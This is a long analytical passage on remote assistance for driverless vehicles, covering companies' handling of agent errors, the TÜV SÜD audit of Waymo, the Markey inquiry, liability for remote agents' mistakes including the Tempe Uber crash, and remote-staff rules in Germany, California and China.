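Quick sanctions work less well for mistakes that only the agent knows about. Suppose an agent realizes, after a car has driven on, that the answer should have been "Yes." Reporting the mistake would help the company find out what the car did next, but the agent could lose certification for it. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty, because regulators decided the information was more useful than the punishment.

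Aurora comes closest to this approach. Employees can report safety concerns to its Safety Organization, which tracks each report until someone resolves it, and the company prohibits retaliation. A written prohibition does not prove that employees trust it. Better evidence would be the number of reports from remote assistance specialists and what Aurora changed as a result, but its letter includes neither. Waymo's letter describes no similar protection, though the company may well have one.

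Aurora also investigates errors differently. It uses established methods for analyzing human error and says an investigation could lead it to change its tools or procedures. This matters when a tool contributed to the mistake. If a prompt combines two questions, as the one in Austin did, several careful agents may misread it. A company that responded by decertifying and retraining each agent would leave the faulty prompt in place. To notice the pattern, it would need to compare the cases, which is easier when reviewers sort mistakes by prompt as well as by agent.

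### How an answer becomes engineering data

Operators' decisions can serve as training data for machine learning. Motional logs each decision that an agent makes about the ADS's plan, and engineers can combine it with what the vehicle recorded at the time. The result is a training example, with the recorded scene as the input and the path that the human reviewed as the correct output. With enough examples, the software can learn to choose such paths without help. Motional calls these plans potentially "high-confidence training data" and expects to share what it learns across the fleet.

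The same event can also help train people. Waymo's trainees practice on recorded events, and May Mobility turns sessions that went badly into simulations for its agents.

Collecting more data of this kind will not fill its gaps. It includes situations in which the ADS requested help, but not those in which it should have done so and instead drove on. If agents approve almost everything, most examples will match what the ADS had already proposed. If an agent's wrong answer enters the data unchecked, engineers may train every car in the fleet to repeat the mistake. Motional does not explain what makes an example "high-confidence," but it would be reasonable to require a second reviewer who has not seen the first agent's answer.

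The log also usually omits the reason for a decision. An agent might send a car wide around a parked truck because the truck's driver has just opened the door. If the log holds only the path, the software may learn to leave extra room around every truck, or may treat the detour as noise. Even if the sensors recorded the door opening, the log would not identify it as the reason for the detour.

Other lessons do not involve machine learning. Each request for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout was reasonable on its own, so somebody at Waymo had to look at the whole event afterward to see that the design needed changing.

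The change engineers make also depends on how they think about the problem. In his 2020 MIT dissertation, *Humanizing autonomy*, Stayton draws on ethnographic fieldwork at a site where developers were working on robotic vehicles, and identifies four strategies for making such vehicles work among people. Developers can map and annotate the world in advance, try to give the vehicle near-complete perception, improve its decision-making, or keep humans in the loop to supervise it.

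If cars kept requesting help at one confusing junction, a developer's response would depend on the strategy they favored. They might annotate the junction on the map, improve the cars' sensors or recognition, or use the agents' answers as examples for the cars' decision-making. A developer who accepts lasting human supervision might leave the cars alone and improve the agents' screen. The log of requests would support any of these choices. Stayton found that the strategies imply different views of how humans and machines should work together, so choosing among them is only partly a technical matter.

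#### What Motional's percentages show

Motional's main evidence that it learns from interventions is a drop in static obstacles' share of its remote interactions, from about 90% to about 6%. The company does not give the totals, so the table starts from an assumed 1,000 requests per 100,000 miles in 2022 and shows three very different outcomes that would all fit the 6% figure.

| Invented case | Requests about static obstacles | Other requests | Total per 100,000 miles |
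|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2026, if other requests stayed the same | 6 | 100 | 106 |
| 2026, if the total stayed the same | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| 2026, if the total doubled | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |

The cars need help about a ninth as often as before in the first outcome and twice as often in the last. The percentages show only how requests about static obstacles changed relative to other requests. For every 100 other requests, there were about 900 about static obstacles in 2022 and about six in 2026. A change this large makes it likely that Motional's software got better at getting around obstacles, as the company says. But the other requests could have increased at the same time, for example if the cars started serving busier pickup areas.

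Waymo writes that improvements have "materially reduced" its requests per mile, which is the right kind of measure, but it does not give the numbers. It also argues that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its ADS, because the ADS resolves most of them itself. That is a reasonable objection to a simple count, but it also applies to the rate per mile, which could fall because the software improved or only because the threshold for sending requests rose.

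### Whose knowledge reaches the engineers

In a small laboratory, the people who help the robot are often the people who can improve it. *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy* draws on a year of participatory ethnography in an engineering research laboratory. The robot was often helpless, and Xu and Hauser, who wrote the paper, describe the roboticists' care for it as genuine, diligent and self-effacing. A roboticist who repeatedly rescues a robot learns why it gets stuck and doesn't need to file a ticket to pass that on. A mobility company divides this work among agents, team leads and engineers who may never meet, so it has to record in databases what one person in the laboratory would remember. Helpers who think their own help is unimportant may not record it.

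Field studies show that on-board operators can have a lot of discretion. In Oxfordshire, for example, operators took over to spare passengers a sudden stop. Remote agents have discretion too, although their tools restrict it more. They decide how long to study a scene and whether to approve a mediocre plan or draw a better one. Waymo instructs its remote agents to escalate if "significant latency" occurs, so unless it has defined the term elsewhere, they have to decide when a delay is significant.

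Engineers may learn what an agent knows from the agent's own explanation or only from logged data. A log entry shows that the agent chose the left-hand path, but an agent who can speak to the engineers could also explain that cars should never have been using that street at school closing time. The Oxfordshire operators could give the developer explanations like this, and one led to a fix. Being able to object is not always enough, as the Chinese driver who complained repeatedly about one intersection found.

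An agent who can only answer "Yes" or "No" has even less opportunity to give feedback, and cannot report that the question is badly worded, that the picture is too dark or that the same car sent the same request yesterday. A button for "I can't tell" and a space for a short comment would let agents report some of these problems. Comments take time to write, though, so agents who are measured on handling time may leave the space empty unless the company excludes the time spent writing them.

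Bringing an argument to engineers can also be someone's job. The social scientists in Stayton's study challenged the developers' four strategies and added a fifth, letting the vehicle communicate with people through external displays. This shows that people who do not write the software can influence what engineers consider. But the debates Stayton describes are between engineers and social scientists who took part in the design process as researchers, and an hourly worker on a night shift has a much weaker position.

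#### Contractors and distance

Aurora and Tesla wrote that they employ their agents directly. Aurora's agents can receive annual bonuses and company shares, and some used to operate its trucks, so they may already know the engineers. Roughly half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where outside vendors oversee them "with direct Waymo supervision." Supervisors there help agents in real time and work with Waymo's program managers to check the quality of the agents' work.

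This may be enough to catch a wrong answer. It works less well when an agent thinks Waymo's question was wrong. The complaint may have to pass through a supervisor, the vendor and a program manager before it reaches an engineer, and any of them can decide not to pass it on. The vendor also wants to keep its contract, so it has a reason to play down its staff's mistakes and their criticism of the client's tools. The Philippines is 15 hours ahead of Arizona, so an agent there who covers a Phoenix morning works through the night and cannot easily join a daytime meeting.

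Waymo's US-based Event Response Team handles collisions, which managers have to take seriously. Agents overseas handle the more routine requests, where a small flaw in a prompt could cause many errors before one leads to a crash. Waymo therefore has as much to learn from routine requests as from collisions, though dividing the work this way may make the routine requests easier to overlook.

The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reports on the Senate hearing of February 4, at which Senator Markey asked Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, where the agents were. Peña said he did not have precise figures on how many worked in each country. Waymo supplied the approximate split in a letter two weeks later. This is weak evidence of how closely the company's leaders follow the work, because an executive can easily lack a number at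 a hearing, but it does suggest that its head of safety did not use the country figures every day.

Contracting out also affects depots. When the Transdev worker whom Reist interviewed entered a reason for disengaging a car's ADS, Waymo could learn from the entry why that car needed help, but not that the worker objected more broadly to letting traffic jams build up. The interview made that objection public, though managers may have heard it too.

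None of this proves that companies ignore contractors' staff or listen more to their own employees, since a company can ignore its employees too, and a good vendor can insist on a fix. A researcher could test this by choosing ten problems that agents had reported, some in Michigan and some in the Philippines, and following each until an engineer changed something or somebody dropped it.

### The TÜV SÜD audit

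Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance program. The auditors reviewed how Waymo trains its agents and applies its policies, and watched operations for several days. They concluded that Waymo follows the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's (AVSC) 2023 best practice for remote assistance. Waymo told the senator that the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counts as remote assistance or remote driving, a question on which an outside auditor's view is better evidence than the company's word alone.

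The value of the conclusion depends on what the best practice requires. Aurora, a member of the consortium, wrote that it led the effort to define remote assistance and that its own program conforms to the best practice. It says the document distinguishes giving advice from driving and gives guidance on training and on how to respond when an event triggers a request. Companies often help write their industry's standards because they know the work best, but they have little reason to write requirements they can't meet. Neither Aurora nor Waymo mentions any limit in the document on wrong answers or on how long a car may wait for an answer.

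TÜV SÜD's auditors checked whether Waymo had suitable processes and followed them. This makes some failures less likely, but it does not measure how often agents err or how the team copes with hundreds of requests at once. A company could therefore pass the audit and still have an agent answer a question wrongly, as happened in Austin about two months after the announcement. Neither that error nor the San Francisco blackout, which came even sooner, shows that TÜV SÜD was mistaken.

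Waymo describes the audit as part of its own safety strategy and presumably commissioned and paid for it. TÜV SÜD had already evaluated the company's program for first responders, and over the same months it audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human driver. TÜV SÜD therefore has an incentive to keep Waymo as a customer. Payment alone is no reason to dismiss the result, since companies also pay their own financial auditors and TÜV SÜD has a reputation to protect, but it does make the details of the audit more important.

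Waymo's announcement gives the conclusion and quotes a TÜV SÜD director, who praises the "discipline" of working through best practices. It does not mention any weaknesses the auditors found, how many agents they observed or which site they visited. The site matters because auditors who went only to Michigan or Arizona would not have seen supervision through vendors firsthand.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

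Five of the seven companies told the senator they were withholding some details to protect confidential information. Waymo argues that request rates would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors, some of them abroad. May Mobility adds that companies measure these things differently, so published figures could mislead. Nuro worries about security and privacy. Aurora and Tesla offered to discuss more in private, and Aurora had already briefed the senator's staff in October 2025.

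Some of these arguments are persuasive. A competitor who knew how often Waymo's cars request help, and how many agents answer, could estimate what each trip costs in remote staff. May Mobility is also right that the figures are hard to compare, since companies count very different events as interventions. A common definition would solve that problem better than withholding the figures, but no single company can impose one.

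The argument is weaker for rules about staff. Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo all described their agents' shifts publicly without obvious harm. A competitor seems unlikely to profit from knowing how many agents lost their certification last year, or how many safety concerns agents reported.

The companies could also have argued that privacy helps people to be honest. A team lead who expects a senator or a lawyer to read a review may write that the agent "followed procedure" and leave out that the prompt was confusing. This is a good reason to protect individual reviews, but it applies much less to yearly totals because they don't expose anyone.

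Confidentiality also affects research on this subject. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) is based on interviews with people who design automated vehicles about what they need from data and what obstacles they face. The researchers recruited one participant per company through their own professional networks and concealed the companies' names. The participants included engineers, a human factors researcher and a manager of data annotation. They can explain what happens to data after it reaches the engineers, but the study cannot show what remote agents tried to tell them.

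Secrecy also limits what companies can learn from one another. Agents at Waymo and Zoox both assess unclear scenes from a screen, so if one company words a prompt badly, the other could easily make the same mistake. Zoox's trainers could learn about the wrong answer in Austin only because the NTSB published it.

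## Who is responsible, and what outsiders can check

If a remote assistance agent's wrong answer leads to an injury, the victim might blame the agent, the agent's employer or the company that built the ADS. The companies and their critics disagree about who should be held responsible, starting with whether the agent had any part in the driving.

### The companies' position and Koopman's roles

The companies say that the ADS drives and agents only advise it. Nuro told Senator Markey that its ADS is "the only driver and operator of the vehicle" in driverless mode. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wrote in its 2023 best practice that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task.

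Koopman divides the work people do into six roles, each with its own safety duty. A person can do any of these roles on site or remotely. Koopman thinks it is a mistake to ask whether someone is a driver or an assistant.

| Role | What the person does | Remote example | Safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion | A remote driver | The same as an ordinary driver's |
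| Supervisor | Watches the ADS and steps in without a request | Someone with a video feed and a stop button | To notice trouble and intervene |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | An agent who judges the color of a traffic light | To take reasonable care over that answer |
| Responder | Deals with an open-ended problem | An agent who handles a crash scene | To make reasonable decisions in time |
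| Standby worker | Waits to take on another role | An agent in a pool | To stay alert enough to respond |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the vehicle fit for service | A technician who assesses a fault warning | To avoid leaving a dangerous vehicle in service |

A decider becomes a responder when the question changes from one such as "Is the light red?" to "What do I do now?" An agent could make this switch within a minute, for example by rejecting a plan and then having to find a way out of a blocked street.

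Koopman argues that the decider has a duty because an agent contributes to the result whenever their answer can change what the vehicle does, and the company would have no reason to ask if no answer could change it. Waymo's ADS acts on an agent's answer in only a minority of its requests, but Koopman's argument still applies to those requests.

He also objects to calling the software responsible. A computer is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care, so he describes the companies' position as "accountability laundering." A company could meet this objection by accepting responsibility for everything its ADS does, including following bad advice. No company makes that commitment in the seven letters, although the senator didn't ask about liability.

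### An agent who answers and an agent who moves the car

In January 2024, a Waymo car drove through a red light because a remote agent had given it a wrong command. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. Nobody reported an injury.

The ADS drove the car in the sense that it steered, accelerated and could still have braked for the moped. But a person misread the signal, and a human driver who made the same mistake would usually be at fault. The companies' description is accurate about what controlled the car but omits why it entered the intersection. The same is true of the school bus case in Austin.

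Koopman's position explains this case better, but it doesn't settle how much blame the agent deserves. An agent who saw a clear red light and pressed the wrong button was careless, but one who had a dark, blurred picture and a few seconds to decide may have done as well as anyone could. The company chooses the picture, the wording of the question and the weight the ADS gives to the answer, so it often has more control over the risk than the agent does.

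Tesla's agents, who may drive a car remotely as a last resort, are a simpler case. While driving, the agent is an operator in Koopman's scheme and has an ordinary driver's duties. The agent is then doing more than advising, and Tesla does not claim otherwise. Tesla's software still limits what the agent can do, so a collision could result from bad steering, a fault in those limits, or both.

Waymo's 2 mph tool for clearing a traffic lane falls between advice and driving. The agent who uses it does not control the car continuously, so is probably not an operator in Koopman's scheme, but still has to check for people near the car.

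Koopman shows why this matters with a variation on the 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over. The real car alerted its remote center but did not wait for a reply. Koopman asks readers to suppose that the car had waited, and that a remote agent had approved the move and then ignored signs that the car was dragging someone. Few people would consider that agent blameless, even though the agent never steered the car. The example is persuasive because a remote worker can injure someone by giving advice as well as by steering, even though the two jobs differ greatly in the latency and skill they demand.

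### Would anyone have to answer for it?

Koopman argues that current US arrangements can leave nobody accountable. He imagines a robotaxi in Oklahoma that cannot determine whether the light is red or whether a shape in the crosswalk is a person. A poorly trained, tired remote agent in Central America tells it to go, and the car kills a pedestrian. Oklahoma treats the automated driving system as responsible for traffic violations, the company says the agent had no safety role, and American courts would struggle to exercise jurisdiction over the agent.

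No company that wrote to the senator describes standards as low as these. Koopman expects competition to push companies toward the cheapest staff that the law permits, and eventually toward chatbots that answer the requests. So far there is little evidence for this forecast. Waymo uses staff abroad but tests and retrains them, and the other six companies keep their agents in the United States.

The victim's family could still sue the companies, so it is also too strong to say that nobody is responsible. In a negligence case, the family would need to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. In a product liability case, they would usually need to show that the ADS was defective, which can require expert witnesses and a long fight over the company's software and data. Yoshida's *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* relays Koopman's warning that product liability cases are much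 more expensive and harder to win. If the agent officially has no safety role and the software has no provable defect, the family might get nothing.

US employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. A court that accepted Koopman's view of the decider could therefore hold the company liable without making the agent pay. An outside vendor between the company and the agent could complicate this, but Koopman wants companies to be accountable whatever their contracts say.

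Of the two ways he considers to close the gap, he prefers holding the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the ADS is engaged. The manufacturer would then be responsible for bad advice because its ADS accepted it. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who criticized companies over sleeping riders, reached a similar conclusion at the Senate hearing in February 2026. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* quotes him as saying, "The companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers."

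This rule seems better because victims would not have to find out whether a person or a program made the mistake before deciding whom to sue, and the company could no longer benefit from the uncertainty. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a related idea to cars with no responsible human on board. Once the government brings the licensing scheme fully into force, a licensed company will be generally responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the trip.

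The other way is to hold agents personally responsible for negligent answers. Koopman advises against it because the agent could become a "moral crumple zone."

### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that public accounts of both focused on the errors of the operators or pilots and paid less attention to the design of the systems they were using.

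On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was supervising the car from the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's final report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never predicted her path correctly. It calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but a one-second delay that Uber had built in to prevent false alarms held back the braking. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while the automated driving system was driving.

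Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact. She had been looking down for roughly a third of the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show and was checking work messages.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their growing reliance on the automation, all because of an inadequate safety culture. Months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Managers could review video of the operators at work but rarely did. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing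 outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case said she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

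The prosecution fits Elish's idea well, because the person nearest to the failure was punished and the company that had made it more likely was not. The idea fits less well when it comes to control, because Vasquez could not change the software or the staffing but could have put down the phone and used the brake at any time. Still, Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, which people do badly even without a phone.

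#### How far the idea applies to remote agents

A remote agent often has less control than Vasquez did. The agent sees what the company's tool displays, answers the question on the screen and usually can't stop the car afterward. A Waymo agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification, regardless of how much the image or prompt contributed to the mistake. If Waymo took no further action, the agent would take the blame for a fault in the tool.

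So far, however, remote agents have escaped public blame more than they have attracted it. Reporters soon learned the name of Vasquez, who sat in the driver's seat, but the agents in the red-light and school bus cases remain anonymous. A company that says its agents have no safety role also cannot easily blame one for a crash. For now, Koopman's accountability gap seems the more immediate problem.

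A company could play down its agents' influence when it advertises its cars, but emphasize that influence when it explains a fatal crash. Admitting an agent's error can cost less than admitting a software defect, because the company can retrain one agent but may have to recall a whole fleet.

The mistakes also differ in kind, because Vasquez failed to act while she was supposed to be watching, whereas an agent who answers wrongly has acted on request. The car in Austin was standing still until the agent answered "No," so the agent had control over a narrow decision. Calling every such agent a moral crumple zone would excuse carelessness that a fair investigation might find. Investigators need the screen recording and the prompt to tell a careless answer from a reasonable one. Koopman wants states to require logs that identify who took part in each interaction.

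### What the law requires of remote staff

Germany created the role of Technical Supervisor when it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021, and it added detailed requirements in a 2022 ordinance. California's DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The state legislature then passed SB 1246, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30. It takes effect on July 1, 2028. China's Ministry of Transport published trial guidelines for commercial services in December 2023.

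| | Germany | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Technical Supervisor | Remote assistant or remote driver | Remote safety officer |
| Qualifications | An engineering degree or technician's certificate, a driver's license and the manufacturer's training | Licensing, permit and training standards set by the DMV; from 2028, remote drivers must work in the US and hold a license valid in California | Training by the operating company and a vocational qualification for the type of transport |
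| Main duties | Approve maneuvers, deactivate the ADS when necessary, assess fault signals, contact passengers after a stop | Help the vehicle continue; carry out emergency officials' requests to stop or move it | Supervise the vehicles and intervene when necessary |
| Vehicles per person | No fixed number | No fixed number | At most three for a fully automated taxi |

#### Germany

The German Technical Supervisor's role is mostly to decide and respond, and the law does not require continuous monitoring. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down truck, it must stop safely, propose a maneuver and give the supervisor the information needed to judge it. The vehicle must also refuse any maneuver that would endanger people. The US companies promise something similar in their letters, but German law makes this a condition for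 using the vehicle.

German law also makes the vehicle's owner generally liable, up to a limit, for injuries the vehicle causes, even if nobody was negligent. The owner must carry liability insurance that also covers the Technical Supervisor. An injured pedestrian can therefore usually claim compensation without proving whether the ADS or the supervisor made the mistake. These rules address much of Koopman's concern about victims, but not whether anyone should be punished.

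Germany regulates remote driving separately. Wolf and colleagues described it as prohibited, but since December 2025 an ordinance has allowed companies to drive vehicles remotely in approved areas for a five-year trial period.

#### California

California distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* announces licensing, permit and training requirements for both. The department had put its proposals out for comment in April 2025 and revised them twice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. In the opening findings of SB 1246, legislators declare that everyone who gives "remote input" to a vehicle must be in the United States to limit latency, but the law's binding location rule covers only remote drivers. The new law therefore doesn't require Waymo to move its remote assistants out of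 the Philippines.

GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the signed text beneath a summary that differs from it. The summary lists a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles and a California license for remote assistants. Neither requirement is in the signed law, and both may come from an earlier draft.

SB 1246 requires manufacturers to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support, rather than a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles. The exception is when the phone network fails for reasons outside their control. This standard suits deciders better than China's limit of three vehicles, which is more suitable for people who must watch vehicles continuously. However, the law does not define "immediately," and its fines do not cover slow answers to the vehicles. The DMV's main sanction is to withhold a permit renewal or expansion unless the manufacturer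 certifies that it complies.

Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to answer emergency calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilize the vehicle or have it moved. San Francisco's dispatchers waited far longer during the blackout.

SB 1246 adds field crews to these duties. From 2028, a company must send a technician immediately when a stopped vehicle blocks traffic or an emergency official requests one. A city can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after such a request. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, cites an August 2025 incident in which a driverless vehicle was stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move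 it.

#### Where agents work, and whether they need a license

Congress may go further for trucks. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers of driverless commercial vehicles to work in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Aurora's agents already work there, so the rule would mainly stop Aurora and its competitors from moving the work abroad later.

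Koopman goes further and suggests that remote staff might have to work in the same state as the vehicles. He argues that this would improve accountability because police and courts can more easily reach someone nearby. Accountability is a stronger reason than latency to keep agents in the country. But a same-state rule would prevent an agent in Michigan from helping a car in Texas, and it would break up the large shared teams that cope best with sudden peaks in demand.

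He and Senator Markey's office also want remote staff to hold driver's licenses. A license shows that someone has learned the rules of the road and gives employers a driving record to check. Motional's staff include a few agents who cannot get a license because of a physical disability. The senator's office mentions them in a footnote and treats them differently from Waymo's overseas agents. This distinction is reasonable because a person who cannot press a pedal may still read a traffic scene well. It also suggests that a test of road rules and scene reading would work better than a license alone.

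### What the Markey inquiry obtained

A letter from one senator doesn't compel answers as a subpoena does, so the companies could choose what to answer. They disclosed a good deal about where agents work and how they train. But none of them answered the question about how often remote sessions take place and in what share of them a person's input changes the vehicle's plan. Those figures would show how much the vehicles rely on people.

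The companies avoided the question about frequency in different ways. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies." Motional reported how the mix of its requests had changed but not how many there were. Tesla skipped the question, going from 1(b) to 1(d) in its letter. Zoox gave neither a figure nor a specific reason for omitting one. Waymo, May Mobility and Nuro claimed confidentiality.

Waymo's claim was also inconsistent. It listed the ratio of agents to vehicles among the details too sensitive to publish, but the same letter gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet, so anyone can calculate the ratio. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported both numbers, without evident harm to the company.

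Senator Markey's office replied that the public needs the rates to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. It was especially worried by Tesla's silence, because Tesla permits remote driving and sells a driver assistance system called "Full Self-Driving" that requires constant supervision. The point about remote driving is fair, but the frequency of requests measures autonomy less well than the office implies, because a cautious ADS may send many requests about situations it could have handled alone.

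The companies' stronger arguments concern competition and comparability. To address the concern about competition, a regulator could publish quarterly totals after a delay, without breaking them down by city or time of day. To make the figures comparable, it could impose common definitions, which no single company can do. The definition of miles also matters, because a company could lower its apparent request rate by adding miles on an empty test track. In Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles under fire for safety concerns, lack of transparency*, Representative Kevin Mullin objects to a federal bill that would collect mileage without specifying public roads.

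Yoshida welcomed the inquiry but thought it did not highlight accountability. The senator asked where agents work, how they qualify and whether they might be drunk, but not who would compensate someone injured by an agent's mistake.

#### What has happened since

On March 31, 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and would soon introduce a bill. The bill would set standards for remote agents' locations, latency and qualifications, and require companies to report on the work. He does not appear to have introduced it by the summer. His later letter to NHTSA about Tesla mentioned his investigation and two other vehicle bills, but no bill on remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The omission is weak evidence, since the letter may not have listed all his bills.

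One of those bills, the AV Safety Data Act, came before the inquiry; the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced it on January 29. It would require companies to report miles traveled, unplanned stops and injuries. These data would help researchers study stranded vehicles but would not show how often agents give advice.

The California Public Utilities Commission's proceeding on robotaxis has produced more detail about one event, the blackout, than the senator's letters did. Filings to the commission include Waymo's count of stops during the blackout and San Francisco's record of delayed ambulances and buses. The commission seems not to have decided whether to require regular figures on remote assistance. SB 1246 allows the DMV to share its records with the commission, so the two agencies would not need to collect the same data separately.

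### Figures that would allow a useful check

Outsiders will soon be able to see more of what happens when vehicles get stuck. The California DMV's new rules require data on immobilized vehicles, system failures, hard braking and miles traveled. From 2028, the department must also publish quarterly summaries for each manufacturer, based on records that include how quickly field crews respond. Waymo and Zoox say they do not ask NHTSA to keep the narratives in their crash reports confidential, so readers can check those narratives for any mention of remote staff.

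These sources would all miss a wrong answer that lets a car drive on without a crash, as in Austin. To find such errors, outsiders need figures on the answers themselves. The number of wrong answers that vehicles act on per million miles is

$$W = r \times a \times e \times c$$

where *r* is the number of requests per million miles, *a* is the share that an agent answers, *e* is the share of those answers that are wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong answers that the ADS follows. The table applies this to two invented companies.

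| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per million miles | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that agents answer | 10% | 100% |
| Answers per million miles | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Share of wrong answers that the ADS follows | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong answers followed per million miles | 0.25 | 5 |

Company B's vehicles send a fifth as many requests, but they act on 20 times as many wrong answers. If regulators published only the request rate the senator wanted, Company B would look better. At Waymo's four million miles a week, Company B's vehicles would act on 20 wrong answers a week rather than one.

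A useful disclosure would therefore break down requests, answers and errors by type of request, because a wrong answer about a school bus matters more than one about a dirty seat. It would also give the share of answers in which agents overruled the ADS's proposed plan, to help show how much protection their approval adds.

The error rate is the hardest of these figures to get right. Reviewers would have to take a large random sample of answers and judge each one from what the agent saw, without knowing how the trip ended. If they checked 6,000 answers and found three errors, their estimate would be 1 in 2,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 700. At 20 checks an hour, the review would take 300 hours, which is feasible for a company with thousands of cars.

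An average waiting time would hide an afternoon like the one in San Francisco, so companies should also report how long the slowest 1% of requests waited and the longest wait in each quarter. They should measure each wait from when the vehicle sends the request until it receives the answer.

Companies would produce all these figures about themselves, so someone else has to be able to check them. The audit Waymo commissioned in 2025 looked at training and procedures. A regulator could instead draw its own random sample from the companies' logs, watch the screen recordings in private and publish only the totals. Agents' names, passengers' faces and the software's design would stay confidential, and the public would have an error rate calculated by the regulator rather than the company.
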